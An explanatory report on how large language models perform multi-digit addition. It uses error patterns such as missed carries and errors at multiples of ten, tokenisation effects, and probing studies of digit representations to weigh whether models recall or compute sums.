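# What wrong answers reveal about how language models add numbers

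## Addition, tokens and the kinds of wrong answer

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The right continuation of "147 + 255 =" is "402", and most recent models produce it. Nobody programs the rules of addition into these models, so whatever ability they have to add comes from training on text.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and several other models on adding pairs of random numbers between 1 and 100 digits long. The accuracy of every model that could not run code dropped far below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of these models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested an older model, GPT-4o, whose accuracy at adding whole numbers fell from nearly 100% on the shortest ones to about 15% on the longest.

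A wrong answer can hint at the method behind it. If a pupil writes 392 for 147 + 255, a teacher can guess that the pupil added each column correctly but forgot to carry. Researchers similarly use the pattern of a language model's wrong sums to try to tell whether it works sums out, recalls them from training, or does some of each.

### Carrying

In decimal notation a digit's value depends on its column, so the 4 in 147 stands for forty. The school method of addition starts with the units. To add 147 and 255, we first add 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the tens column, 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. In the hundreds column, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402.

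The total of the digits that stand in a column (9, for the tens) is the raw column sum. With the incoming carry added, it is the column sum (10). Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, from which this example comes, write the method as three formulas. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let $t_i$ be the raw column sum of column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry that enters it, with $c_0 = 0$. Then

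$$T_i = t_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor$$

where $T_i$ is the column sum, $s_i$ is the digit to write (the remainder after division by 10) and the last formula rounds down to a whole number. With two numbers the carry never exceeds 1, since even 9 + 9 + 1 is only 19. With more numbers it can be larger. In 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 the units total 23, so a 2 moves into the tens.

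In 147 + 255, the tens column produces a carry only because it receives one from the units. This is a cascading carry, and it lets a digit at the far right determine one at the far left. If we replace 255 with 252, the units add to 9 and produce no carry, the tens also add to 9, and the answer changes from 402 to 399, which differs in every digit.

### How a model writes a sum

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The network then runs once over all the tokens so far, in what is called a forward pass, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token (in arithmetic tests, usually the most probable one), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again.

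An answer therefore appears with its most significant digit first, while carries move from right to left. If a model writes one digit per token, its first token after "147 + 255 =" should be 4. Whether 4 or 3 is correct depends on the units column, but the model won't write the units digit until two passes later. Any work on the carry has to happen within the first pass, without written steps, and the model can't change the digit afterwards. Bie and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can in principle perform addition exactly. Training may or may not produce a model that does so.

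Tokenisers differ in how they cut up digits. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, use the number 8302080 as an example:

| Tokeniser | Tokens for 8302080 | Examples of models |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 |
| Groups of three digits, from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 |

Anthropic and Google do not publish every detail of their commercial tokenisers, but Bie and colleagues infer from token counts returned by the companies' own software that Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits in threes and Gemini 2.5 takes them singly. GPT-3, from 2020, had no regular rule for splitting numbers. Its vocabulary came from strings that were frequent in a body of text, so a number such as 710 could have its own token while 711 had to be assembled from pieces.

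Grouping digits into tokens changes what the model must do in a single pass. Meta's Llama 3 has a token for every number of up to three digits, so it writes 402 in one step and must get the carries between all three columns right at once. When longer numbers are grouped from the left, the answer's groups can cover different columns from those of the numbers being added. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the model receives 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6 and should write 118 · 315 · 36. Because the answer is one digit longer, its first group ends at the hundred-thousands, while 830 ends at the ten-thousands. Commas fix this because each one becomes a separate token, so 8,302,080 is split into 8, 302 and 080, which line up with the columns of the answer. Singh and Strouse found that the older GPT models added far more accurately with the commas in place.

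This report focuses on the errors that models make without a calculator, code or written working. A model that writes out each column can start from the right, as a pupil would, and use new forward passes for every step, so its final answer reveals little about what one pass can do. When a model uses code to add, the network does none of the arithmetic. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually computed the sum with a short script, and its remaining errors came from not calling the tool or from miscopying its result.

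Researchers get a direct answer in several ways. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to output only the number. Baeumel and colleagues present a bare "147 + 255 = " for the model to complete. Bie and colleagues end their prompt with "Write just the answer", which does not guarantee a direct answer because some of the models they tested can reason at length before the visible reply. The paper gives no reasoning settings, so its results may mix direct answers with answers reached through hidden reasoning.

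### Recalling, computing and estimating

The simplest way for a model to get 402 would be to reproduce "147 + 255 = 402" from its training text. This method, called whole-sum lookup, requires the model to memorize each sum separately, and there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million of four-digit numbers.

Digit-by-digit computation produces each digit of the answer from the digits in its column, plus some rule for carries. It doesn't have to work through the columns in the order taught in school. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analysed a very small network trained only to add and found that it splits the task into parallel streams, one for each digit. Any procedure of this type still needs a way to find single-digit sums such as 7 + 5 = 12. It could use a single-digit table, a memorised set of the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to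 9 + 9.

A model might also make a value estimate, which means treating numbers as approximate quantities, roughly as a person does when placing them along a ruler by eye. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a model that holds 120 as a quantity with 1% noise and so may write 121. Errors from a value estimate should cluster near the correct answer.

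A model that adds digit by digit using a single-digit table recalls sums such as 7 + 5 and computes the rest. This is one reason why the common question of whether a model has memorised its sums or computes them is too coarse. In the exercise that Yang and colleagues call "digit add", the model must add two numbers column by column and ignore every carry. For 12345 and 34567 the result is 46802, whereas the true sum is 46912. Suppose a model gave 46802 when asked for the ordinary sum. Five correct recollections from the table, with no carrying, would be enough to produce it. Neither "computed" nor "memorised" would describe that answer well, because the model would have carried out only half the procedure and need not have seen the whole sum before.

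Some methods fit neither word well. In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, shows a model adding by remainders. For 6 + 8, the model adds the remainders after division by 5 (1 + 3 = 4) and, in parallel, does the same for division by 2 and by 10. Those three remainders determine only the last digit of the answer, so the model must determine the answer's size some other way.

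A model may also use several methods on the same sum. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) cites earlier work in which some components of a network approximated the size of an answer while others handled its exact digits. A wrong answer from such a model could have the right size and a wrong digit, or the reverse, depending on which part failed. It is more informative to ask what the model has stored (a whole sum, or the sum of two digits) and how the model uses it.

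### Measuring a wrong answer

According to Levy and Geva, models that get the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. There are four common ways to express how wrong such an answer is.

The signed error is the model's answer minus the correct one. To count the digits that differ, Yang and colleagues line the two numbers up at the units and compare them column by column, counting a missing digit as wrong. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character replacements, insertions or deletions that turns one string into the other. Relative error is the size of the signed error divided by the correct answer. Bolton and colleagues write it as $|\hat{y} - y| / y$, where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the correct one.

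| Answer (correct: 833) | Signed error | Digits that differ | Edit distance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 633 | -200 | 1 | 1 | 24.0% |
| 823 | -10 | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 834 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

All three are digit-wise errors, which differ from the correct answer in one or a few digits, however far apart the values are. The two measures that count characters give all three the same score. Levy and Geva describe the typical mistake as similar to the correct answer as a string but distant in value. That fits 633 well, but 834 is just as similar a string and is close in value. The signed error shows directly which column went wrong. An answer of 834 is also ambiguous, unlike 633, because a slip in the units digit and a slightly noisy value estimate would both produce it.

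A wrong answer can be close in value to the correct one without sharing any of its digits. If the correct answer is 400 and the model writes 399, the signed error is -1 and every digit is wrong. Edit distance and the count of differing digits can also disagree. If the model drops a 3 from 833 and writes 83, its answer is one edit away from the correct string but differs in two digits when the units are lined up, because the tens digit is wrong and the hundreds digit is missing.

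The term "relative error" covers more than one formula. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) defines it as the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the model's answer and the correct one. With the natural logarithm, this nearly matches the formula of Bolton and colleagues for small errors, but the two can differ widely for large ones. Under their formula, an answer ten times too large scores 9 and an answer ten times too small scores 0.9, whereas the logarithmic formula gives both the same score.

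All of these measures depend on which number in the reply is taken as the answer. Bie and colleagues delete commas, then take the run of digits with the smallest edit distance to the correct sum. If that sum is 1234, they count a reply as correct even if it first gives 1234 and then settles on 9999, but they count "1 234" as wrong because of the space. The rule is lenient overall, but a few recorded errors could be due only to formatting.

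### What "errors at multiples of ten" can mean

The phrase can refer to the signed error, to the wrong answer itself, or to the numbers in the question.

Levy and Geva apply the term to the signed error, which is also how the rest of this report mainly uses it. They found that most of the wrong sums they collected from Llama 3 miss by a multiple of 10 or 100. For whole numbers, the signed error is a multiple of 10 exactly when the model's units digit is correct, and a multiple of 100 exactly when its last two digits are. If the correct sum is 833, for example, 823 and 633 count because they miss by 10 and 200, but 834 doesn't, because it misses by 1.

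An answer of 830 is a different kind of error. It is a round number with a signed error of -3 and the wrong units digit. Rounding could produce such answers, and so could a preference for numbers that are common in text. GPT-3's frequency-based vocabulary reflects how common round numbers are. Singh and Strouse found that it has a token for nearly every three-digit multiple of ten but lacks tokens for some other three-digit numbers.

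Someone could also mean that a model tends to fail on sums that contain round numbers, such as 140 + 260. That would describe which sums are hard, but not how far off the answers are.

When the correct sum is round, an answer is round exactly when its signed error is a multiple of ten, so the first two senses coincide. For example, if the correct answer is 840 and the model writes 830, the answer is round and the error is a multiple of ten. Only test sums that end in a digit other than 0 can distinguish a model that gets the units digit right from one that tends to produce round numbers.

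## What each way of adding predicts about the errors

### The argument in the GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, contains an early attempt to infer a language model's method from its wrong sums. The researchers gave the model 2,000 random problems of each type, with some solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got 100% of the two-digit additions and 80.2% of the three-digit additions right. It got about a quarter of the four-digit additions and subtractions right, and about a tenth of the five-digit ones.

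To check whether GPT-3 was reciting answers, the researchers searched its training data for the three-digit test problems. They looked for each addition in two forms, which for 147 + 255 would be "147 + 255 =" and "147 plus 255". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions (0.8%) and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions (0.1%). They also inspected the wrong answers and noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1. They give no count of these mistakes. Their argument has six steps:

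1. A model can recall a whole sum only if that sum occurred in its training data.
2. Almost none of the test sums occurred there.
3. So recall explains almost none of the correct answers.
4. Many wrong answers are what a person would get by forgetting to carry.
5. A flawed calculation would produce such answers, but a memorised table would not.
6. So GPT-3 was attempting the calculation.

In *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, an online forum thread about the paper, one commenter objected that the search was too simple because training text can state a sum in prose. A search for "200 + 150 =" would miss the commenter's example, a 350-calorie breakfast with 200 calories from one food and 150 from another. It would also miss a sum laid out in columns.

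This objection weakens step 2. However, GPT-3's accuracy of 80.2% means it answered about 1,604 sums correctly. If it recalled all of those answers, at least 1,587 of the sums must have been in the training data in a form that the search couldn't match. That seems unlikely for random three-digit sums, although the search alone can't rule it out.

The thread's other objection, which it credits to a user called abergal, concerns step 5. A model that had memorised the sums of single digits and applied them to each column would also fail to carry. For 147 + 255 it would write 392, just like the pupil who forgot to carry. The researchers were presumably thinking of a table of whole sums, where a missed carry would be an odd error.

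GPT-3 got basically all the two-digit sums right. A reply in the thread concluded that it must usually carry, but the results are weak evidence for this, because GPT-3 could conceivably have stored the answers to all of these sums, including those that need a carry. According to *bpe blues +*, an essay on how GPT's tokeniser divides text, every one-digit and two-digit number is a single token, and there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

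The three-digit results are more informative. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less, so the chance that a random three-digit sum has no carry from the units or the tens is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. A model that used a single-digit table and never carried would get only those sums right. GPT-3 got 80.2% right, so even if it made no mistakes on the carry-free sums, it must have solved about 72% of the others. Those correct answers show that GPT-3 was doing more than looking up digits, as long as it had not memorised the sums whole. The missed carries alone would not show this.

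GPT-3 may still have recalled some answers. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) describes an informal test in which the model correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the researchers removed the final 1 from the second number, GPT-3 still answered 99999999, although the correct sum was now 21111110. They guessed that the model remembered the first sum because it occurs often on the internet. We can't tell from one example how common this is, but it shows what recalling a similar sum could look like. The answer is far too large and wrong in all eight digits, but it is correct for a question that looks almost the same.

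### Wrong answers from people

Researchers studying human arithmetic had already used errors as evidence of faulty procedures and faulty recall. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) described pupils whose wrong answers looked careless but followed a consistent rule. One pupil, who gave 1345 for 328 + 917, correctly carried a 1 from the units but then added it in every later column, as a child might after counting carries on their fingers and forgetting to fold them back. The correct sum is 1245, so the signed error is +100.

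In subtraction, a common faulty rule is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. That gives 14222 for 15300 - 9522 instead of 5778. Another is to line the numbers up on the left, so that 185 - 13 becomes 185 - 130 and the pupil answers 55. Brown and colleagues represented the correct method as a network of small procedures, replaced some of these with faulty versions, and ran the result on the same problems to see whether it reproduced the pupil's answers. They warned that different faults can give the same answer to a problem.

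In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) used "bug" to mean a consistent faulty procedure. To say that a pupil had a bug, they required it to predict both which problems on a test the pupil would get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. They contrasted bugs with slips, in which someone who knows the method does something unintended. GPT-3's missed carries would not count as a bug by this standard, because the model solved most of the sums that needed a carry. An occasional fault is harder to identify, because almost any wrong answer fits one.

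Adults' mistakes in multiplication show what errors of recall look like. Adults mostly know the times tables by heart, and their wrong answers tend to come from elsewhere in the tables. *Time Course of Error Priming in Number-Fact Retrieval* (Campbell and Clark, 1989) reports an earlier finding by Campbell and Graham that 89% of adults' errors in simple multiplication were correct answers to other problems, such as 24 or 28 for 3 × 7. In Campbell and Clark's own four experimental conditions, the figure was between 90% and 94%.

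To interpret such a figure, we need a null baseline, which is how often the pattern would appear among wrong answers if the proposed explanation were false. The problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 have 31 different products. If people's wrong answers were equally likely to be any whole number from 4 to 81, about 39% of them would be products of other problems by chance. Since 89% is far above that, the finding is good evidence of recall. The errors also tend to be further from the correct answer than we would expect if people were estimating its value. *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, a large study of simple sums and products, notes that people are more likely to answer 6 × 8 with 42 or 54, the neighbouring entries in the multiplication table, than with 47 or 49.

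Errors of recall can also get some of the digits right. *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication* cites a reanalysis by Domahs and colleagues, who found that most of adults' wrong products had the same tens digit as the correct one, as in 6 × 8 = 42. If we didn't know that people learn the times tables by heart, we might take this for a slip in a digit-by-digit calculation. So a wrong answer with mostly correct digits doesn't by itself show that a model computed the answer.

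### Expected errors for sums from 0 to 999

We can compare explanations for a language model's errors by working out what wrong answers each would produce. The figures below assume random test sums with answers from 0 to 999, and include only wrong answers. The examples use 147 + 255 = 402.

| Source of the error | Example | Signed error | Share of errors that are multiples of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
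| Random wrong answer | 718 | +316 | 9.9% |
| One digit of the answer replaced at random | 452 | +50 | 67% |
| Value estimate with a standard deviation of 5 | 405 | +3 | about 2% |
| Exact units digit combined with a value estimate | 412 | +10 | 100% |
| Missed carry | 392 | -10 | 100% |
| Misread digit (147 read as 141) | 396 | -6 | 67% |
| Recall of a sum with one digit different (147 + 235) | 382 | -20 | 67% |
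| Recall of a sum with one number in common (147 + 368) | 515 | +113 | about 10% |
| Dropped addend (255 left out) | 147 | -255 | about 10% |

**Random answers and replaced digits.** Each correct answer has 999 possible wrong ones, and 99 of these share its units digit. A random wrong answer is therefore off by a multiple of ten with probability 99/999, or 9.9%. Only 9 share its last two digits, so the probability of being off by a multiple of 100 is 0.9%.

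Suppose the model has the right answer but replaces one of its three digits with a different one, and each column is equally likely to be affected. The signed error is a multiple of ten unless the units digit changes, so two thirds of the errors are multiples of ten. One third are multiples of 100. For answers with $n$ digits, the share of multiples of ten is $(n-1)/n$, which is 50% with two digits and 90% with ten. For random answers, the share stays at about 10% whatever the length. We'd therefore expect replaced digits to give a figure of 67% only if the answers have three digits.

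The share also depends on whether errors affect single digits or whole tokens. If a model writes a three-digit answer as a single token and picks that token at random, all three digits change together, and the share falls back to 9.9%. Such a model could reach 67% only if something inside it handled the digits separately.

**Value estimates.** Suppose the model holds the correct value with some noise, and writes down the nearest whole number. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5, the probability of a signed error $e$ is

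$$P(e) = \Phi\left(\frac{e+0.5}{5}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{e-0.5}{5}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This gives a probability of 8.0% for $e = 0$, which is a correct answer. The errors +10 and -10 together have a probability of 2.17%, and +20 and -20 add only about 0.005%. Dividing by the 92.0% of answers that are wrong, we get a share of 2.4%.

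More noise raises this figure, to 6.3% with $\sigma = 10$ and 9.3% with $\sigma = 50$. It never exceeds 10%, because very wide noise spreads the errors almost evenly over all ten possible units digits. So if far more than 10% of the errors are multiples of ten, that counts against a pure value estimate, however noisy.

Errors that are all multiples of ten are consistent with a method that uses a value estimate for only part of the answer. A model might find the units digit exactly, estimate the total separately, and write the number ending in that digit that is closest to its estimate. If the correct answer is 402 and its estimate is 409, it writes 412. If the estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 5, the model would be wrong about 32% of the time. Every error would be a multiple of ten, and 99% would be +10 or -10.

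**Missed carries.** The units column never receives a carry, so a missed carry can't change the units digit. If the model misses the carry out of the units and does everything else correctly, its signed error is -10. If it misses only the carry out of the tens, the error is -100. If it misses both, the error is -110, as when it answers 324 instead of 434 for 178 + 256.

The sign of the error therefore helps to distinguish a missed carry from an estimate with an exact units digit, which would be too high as often as too low. *Common Errors in Mental Computation of Students in Grades 3* (McIntosh, 2002) shows why the sign matters in an analysis of answers from 3,035 pupils who did sums in their heads. In additions and subtractions with larger numbers, the most common error was to be off by 1, followed by being off by 10. For 58 + 34 = 92, a third of the wrong answers in grades 7 and 8 were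 82 or 102. A forgotten carry would explain 82 but not 102. McIntosh suggests that the pupils lost track while counting up in tens, which can explain both.

Other mistakes with carrying can change the units digit. Brown and colleagues describe a boy, whose teacher had thought his errors were random, who wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit whenever a column came to more than 9. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191 instead of 4803, a signed error of -1612. The 100% in the table applies only to carries that the model leaves out.

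**Misread digits and similar sums.** If a model misreads one digit of a three-digit number, the answer is off by the difference between the two digits, times 1, 10 or 100 depending on the column. Two thirds of these errors are multiples of ten, the same share as when a digit of the answer is replaced. But a misread digit can also change the carries, which changes several digits of the answer. For example, a model that reads 147 as 141 in 147 + 255 answers 396 instead of 402, so all three digits are wrong. In such cases, counting the wrong digits can distinguish a misread digit from a replaced one.

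Recalling a similar sum can produce the same wrong answer as misreading the question. A model might write 382 for 147 + 255 because it read the first 5 in 255 as a 3 and then added correctly, or because it remembered 147 + 235 = 382 from training. Recall is a more likely explanation if the similar sum is common in the training data, as 12345678 + 87654321 probably is and 147 + 235 probably isn't.

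If the model recalls answers, the share of its errors that are multiples of ten also depends on which sums it is likely to confuse, so recall alone predicts no particular share. If it confuses sums that have only one number in common, the other number is effectively random, and about 10% of errors will be multiples of ten. If it confuses sums that are close in value, such as 147 + 255 and 148 + 255, most errors will be small, as they are for a value estimate.

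**Dropped addends.** If the model leaves out one of the numbers, the signed error is minus that number, which is a multiple of ten only when the number itself is. For random numbers that happens about 10% of the time, no more often than with random answers. It is easier to test this explanation directly, by checking whether the wrong answer equals the sum of all the numbers but one. In 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model that left out the last number would write 694.

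**Whole-sum lookup.** Lookup has no row in the table because it doesn't determine what happens when the model has no stored answer. The errors then depend on the method the model falls back on. If it guesses, 9.9% of the errors will be multiples of ten. If it makes a rough estimate, the share will be lower, and if it adds digit by digit, the share could be much higher. Lookup makes firmer predictions about which sums the model gets right, since these should be the ones that were common in training, but those predictions need separate tests.

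### What 100 errors can tell us

Suppose we collect 100 wrong answers from a model and find that 60 of them are off by a multiple of ten. A likelihood ratio tells us how many times more probable this result is under one explanation than under another. If explanation A gives each error a probability $p_A$ of being a multiple of ten, explanation B gives it $p_B$, and the errors are independent, then for $k$ multiples of ten among $n$ errors

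$$\text{LR} = \left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose method A replaces one digit of the correct answer at random, and method B gives a random wrong answer. The probability that an error is a multiple of ten is $p_A = 2/3$ under A and $p_B = 99/999$ under B. Each error that is a multiple of ten therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio of A to B by 6.73, and each other error multiplies it by 0.37. With 60 errors that are multiples of ten and 40 that are not, the ratio is about $2.5 \times 10^{32}$ in favour of A. If B is instead a value estimate with a standard deviation of 5, the ratio is about $10^{68}$.

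Ten errors can be enough to tell these explanations apart. If seven of the ten are multiples of ten, that result is about 32,000 times as likely under the replaced-digit explanation as under the random-answer explanation. The share of multiples of ten is therefore a useful measure even for models that rarely make mistakes.

A large ratio can still mislead, because it compares only the two explanations we chose. Suppose that 30 of the 100 errors were multiples of ten. The ratio would favour the random answer over the replaced digit by about 250,000 to 1, but neither explanation would fit, since 30 is three times as many as random answers should produce. A mixture in which about 35% of the errors are replaced digits and the rest are random would make this result nearly six million times more likely than random answers alone would. Choosing the 35% to fit the result exaggerates the mixture's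 advantage a little, but not nearly enough to explain it.

The share of multiples of ten also leaves out useful information about the errors. Suppose every error in our sample is either -10 or -100. Missed carries would produce this pattern, provided the model never misses two at once. A randomly replaced digit would produce one of those two errors only about 7% of the time, because it could just as easily produce +30 or -500. Each such error is therefore about 15 times as likely under a missed carry as under a random replacement, and ten of them are more than 500 billion times as likely. The evidence is stronger still if we find that each sum had a carry into the column where the answer is too low. But a single error of +10 would show that missed carries can't explain every error.

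### Why a table and real carrying can tie

The likelihood ratio also makes the forum objection to the GPT-3 argument more precise. One model might look up each column in a single-digit table and never carry, while another carries but sometimes forgets to. Both get 158 + 231 = 389 right because it has no carry. On a sum with exactly one carry, the only error of this kind that either can make is to omit that carry. For 158 + 237 = 395, the table gives 385, and so does a forgotten carry. Given that the answer is wrong, both explanations make 385 certain, so the ratio is 1 for each such error and $1^{100} = 1$ for a hundred of them.

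Sums with two carries can distinguish these two models. For 178 + 256 = 434, the model that never carries always writes 324, an error of -110. A model that misses each carry independently 10% of the time will, when it errs, usually miss just one and write 424 or 334. Only about 5% of its errors on such sums will be -110, so each answer of 324 favours the model that never carries by about 19 to 1, while a single 424 is decisive evidence against that model.

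Correct answers also help distinguish between the methods, because a model that never carries can't solve a sum that needs a carry. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) allows this comparison. It trains very small models on two-digit sums and tests them on three-digit sums. In one test set, no carry reaches the hundreds, as in 241 + 320. In another, a carry does reach the hundreds, as in 289 + 173. A bare table would solve none of the second set. In the first set, it would fail only where the units produce a carry, as in 247 + 325 = 572, for which it gives 562. The study also tests two-digit sums written in the three-digit layout, to show whether a model's errors come from carrying or only from the unfamiliar format.

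One commenter in the forum thread asked whether GPT-3 ever carries a 1 when it shouldn't. A model could get some carry sums right by sometimes adding an extra 1 regardless of the digits, but it would also get some sums that need no carry wrong, answering 571 or 661 instead of 561. If extra carries are rare on these sums and correct carries are common on sums that need them, whatever produces the carry must depend on the digits.

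That leaves a model with a single-digit table and a carry rule that usually works. It gives each possible answer, right or wrong, with the same probability as a model that "really" carries but occasionally makes mistakes, as long as carrying fails equally often in both. We couldn't tell them apart with any set of sums, because they are the same method described in two ways.

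## Errors that are exact multiples of ten

Levy and Geva base their finding about multiples of ten on 5,000 sums that they gave to Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each sum had seven numbers and a correct answer below 1,000. The model gets only about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, so it made many mistakes.

The paper shows the errors in a histogram and reports that most are exact multiples of 10 or 100, but it doesn't give the share. Random answers or a pure value estimate would produce such errors at most about 10% of the time, far less than even a bare majority. Llama 3 writes each of these answers as a single token, so something inside the network must determine the units digit at least partly separately from the rest of the answer.

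Levy and Geva also varied the number of addends from four to eight. In about 80% of Llama's errors, only one digit of the answer was wrong. That alone is weak evidence against the model estimating the sum's value. An estimate with a standard deviation of 2 would mostly miss by 1, 2 or 3, which usually changes only the units digit, so about 80% of its errors would also have a single wrong digit. But that digit would almost always be the units digit, and in Llama's errors it often wasn't.

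GPT-4o, a larger model, showed the same pattern. It made few errors on simple sums, so the researchers gave it more numbers to add at once. (The main text of the paper gives 20 numbers per sum, while the appendix and the histogram caption give 15.) Again, most errors were multiples of ten. When the researchers instead used numbers with more digits, errors at multiples of 100 and 1,000 also appeared. Mistakes in single digits would produce this pattern, since a longer answer has more columns, but so would faulty carries in those columns.

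### Comparing two numbers

In the second task, Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, instead of asking it to add them. The numbers ranged from 0 to 999, and those in each pair differed in exactly one digit, as 121 and 171 do.

| Digit that differs | Pairs tested | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,491 | 259 | 5.8% |
| Tens | 4,491 | 140 | 3.1% |
| Hundreds | 4,410 | 356 | 8.1% |

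The paper describes the errors as distributed about equally between the digits, but the rate for the hundreds is 2.6 times the rate for the tens. The test covered nearly all of the 4,500 such pairs that exist for each digit, so an unlucky sample can't explain the gap. The form of the question might explain part of it. The 4,500 figure counts each pair once, so the model apparently saw each pair in only one order, and a tendency to name the first or the second number could have affected the rates.

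The unequal rates are still strong evidence against a value estimate. Numbers that differ only in the units digit are at most 9 apart, while numbers that differ only in the hundreds digit are at least 100 apart. Differences in the hundreds should therefore be the easiest for a model that compares approximate quantities, but they were the hardest.

To get 5.8% of the units pairs wrong, a model would need to estimate the difference between the two numbers with a standard deviation of about 1.3. A difference of 10 would then be more than seven standard deviations, so the model would almost never get a tens or hundreds pair wrong, but Llama got 496 of them wrong. If the noise in the estimate grew with the size of the numbers, the error rates would change, but the hundreds pairs would still be the easiest.

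If the model read every digit equally reliably, its error rates would be equal, and the paper doesn't explain the excess in the hundreds. A fifth of the hundreds pairs match a one- or two-digit number with a three-digit number, such as 21 with 121, and these pairs may cause the excess. Measuring their error rates separately would show whether they do.

### Reading digits from the activations

Both results led Levy and Geva to suspect that the model represents a number as separate digits. They tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's activations (the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next).

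Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, had already found evidence that a number's value can be read along a straight line in the activations. Their probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values. But Levy and Geva point out that the probes rarely recovered the exact number, which a model needs to add correctly.

Their own probes place each digit on a circle, like the hours on a clock that has ten hours instead of twelve. In base $b$, the digit $t$ belongs at the point

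$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right]$$

To train a probe for one layer and one digit position, they feed the model many numbers and record the activations $h$ for each. They then find the matrix $P$ that brings $Ph$ as close as possible to the correct points:

$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_{(h,\,t)} \left\lVert P'h - \text{circle}_b(t) \right\rVert^2$$

They read a digit from new activations by measuring the angle of the point $Ph$ and multiplying it by $b/2\pi$. In base 10, for example, an angle of 108 degrees means 3, and the opposite angle, 288 degrees, means 8.

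They used whole numbers up to 2,000, with 1,800 for training and the other 200 for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the average accuracy from the third layer onwards.

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2000 (the whole number as one digit) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

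The other bases they tried all scored 0.16 or less.

The scoring rule exaggerates the difference between base 10 and the smallest bases. A number up to 2,000 can have 11 binary digits, and the probes must get all of them right. If errors in different digits are independent, a score of 0.16 means the probes read each binary digit correctly about 85% of the time. Bases 9 and 11 make a fairer comparison, because numbers in this range have at most four digits in either base, just as in base 10. Both score about 0.1 or less, so the activations do seem to favour base 10 in particular.

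Levy and Geva note the high score for base 5 but don't explain it. It may be high because 5 divides 10. The last base-5 digit of a number depends only on its last decimal digit, and the last two base-5 digits depend only on the last two decimal digits. A model that stores decimal digits therefore stores much of the information a probe uses to predict base-5 digits. The same is true of base 2, but there the probes have to predict many more digits correctly.

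Base-10 digits are not very surprising in Mistral 7B, because its tokeniser splits numbers into single digits. Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token with an arbitrary index in its vocabulary, so it had to learn from text that this token has a 7 in the middle. The probes even worked to some extent on numbers written as words, though they were not trained on any. For the words from "zero" to "fifty", accuracy on Llama 3 reached 68.6% in the best layer.

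The model may still represent the value of the whole number, even though the base-2000 probe failed to find it. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues argue in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that earlier probes did not suit the wave-like patterns in which models store numbers. With a probe suited to these patterns, they recovered numeric values with near-perfect accuracy from the input embeddings (the activations that each token starts with) of a range of open models. The finding that the model represents decimal digits is therefore more secure than the finding that it lacks the whole value.

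### Changing a digit

A model may contain information that it never uses, so Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles by changing them and watching the output. For every number from 0 to 999, they gave the model a prompt like "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with the same number. At the third layer, they reversed the direction of the part of the activations that the probe reads for one digit. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to it and drops any carry. If the model relies on the circle, reversing the tens digit of 375 should make it answer 325.

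| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to it | Random numbers that would be close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

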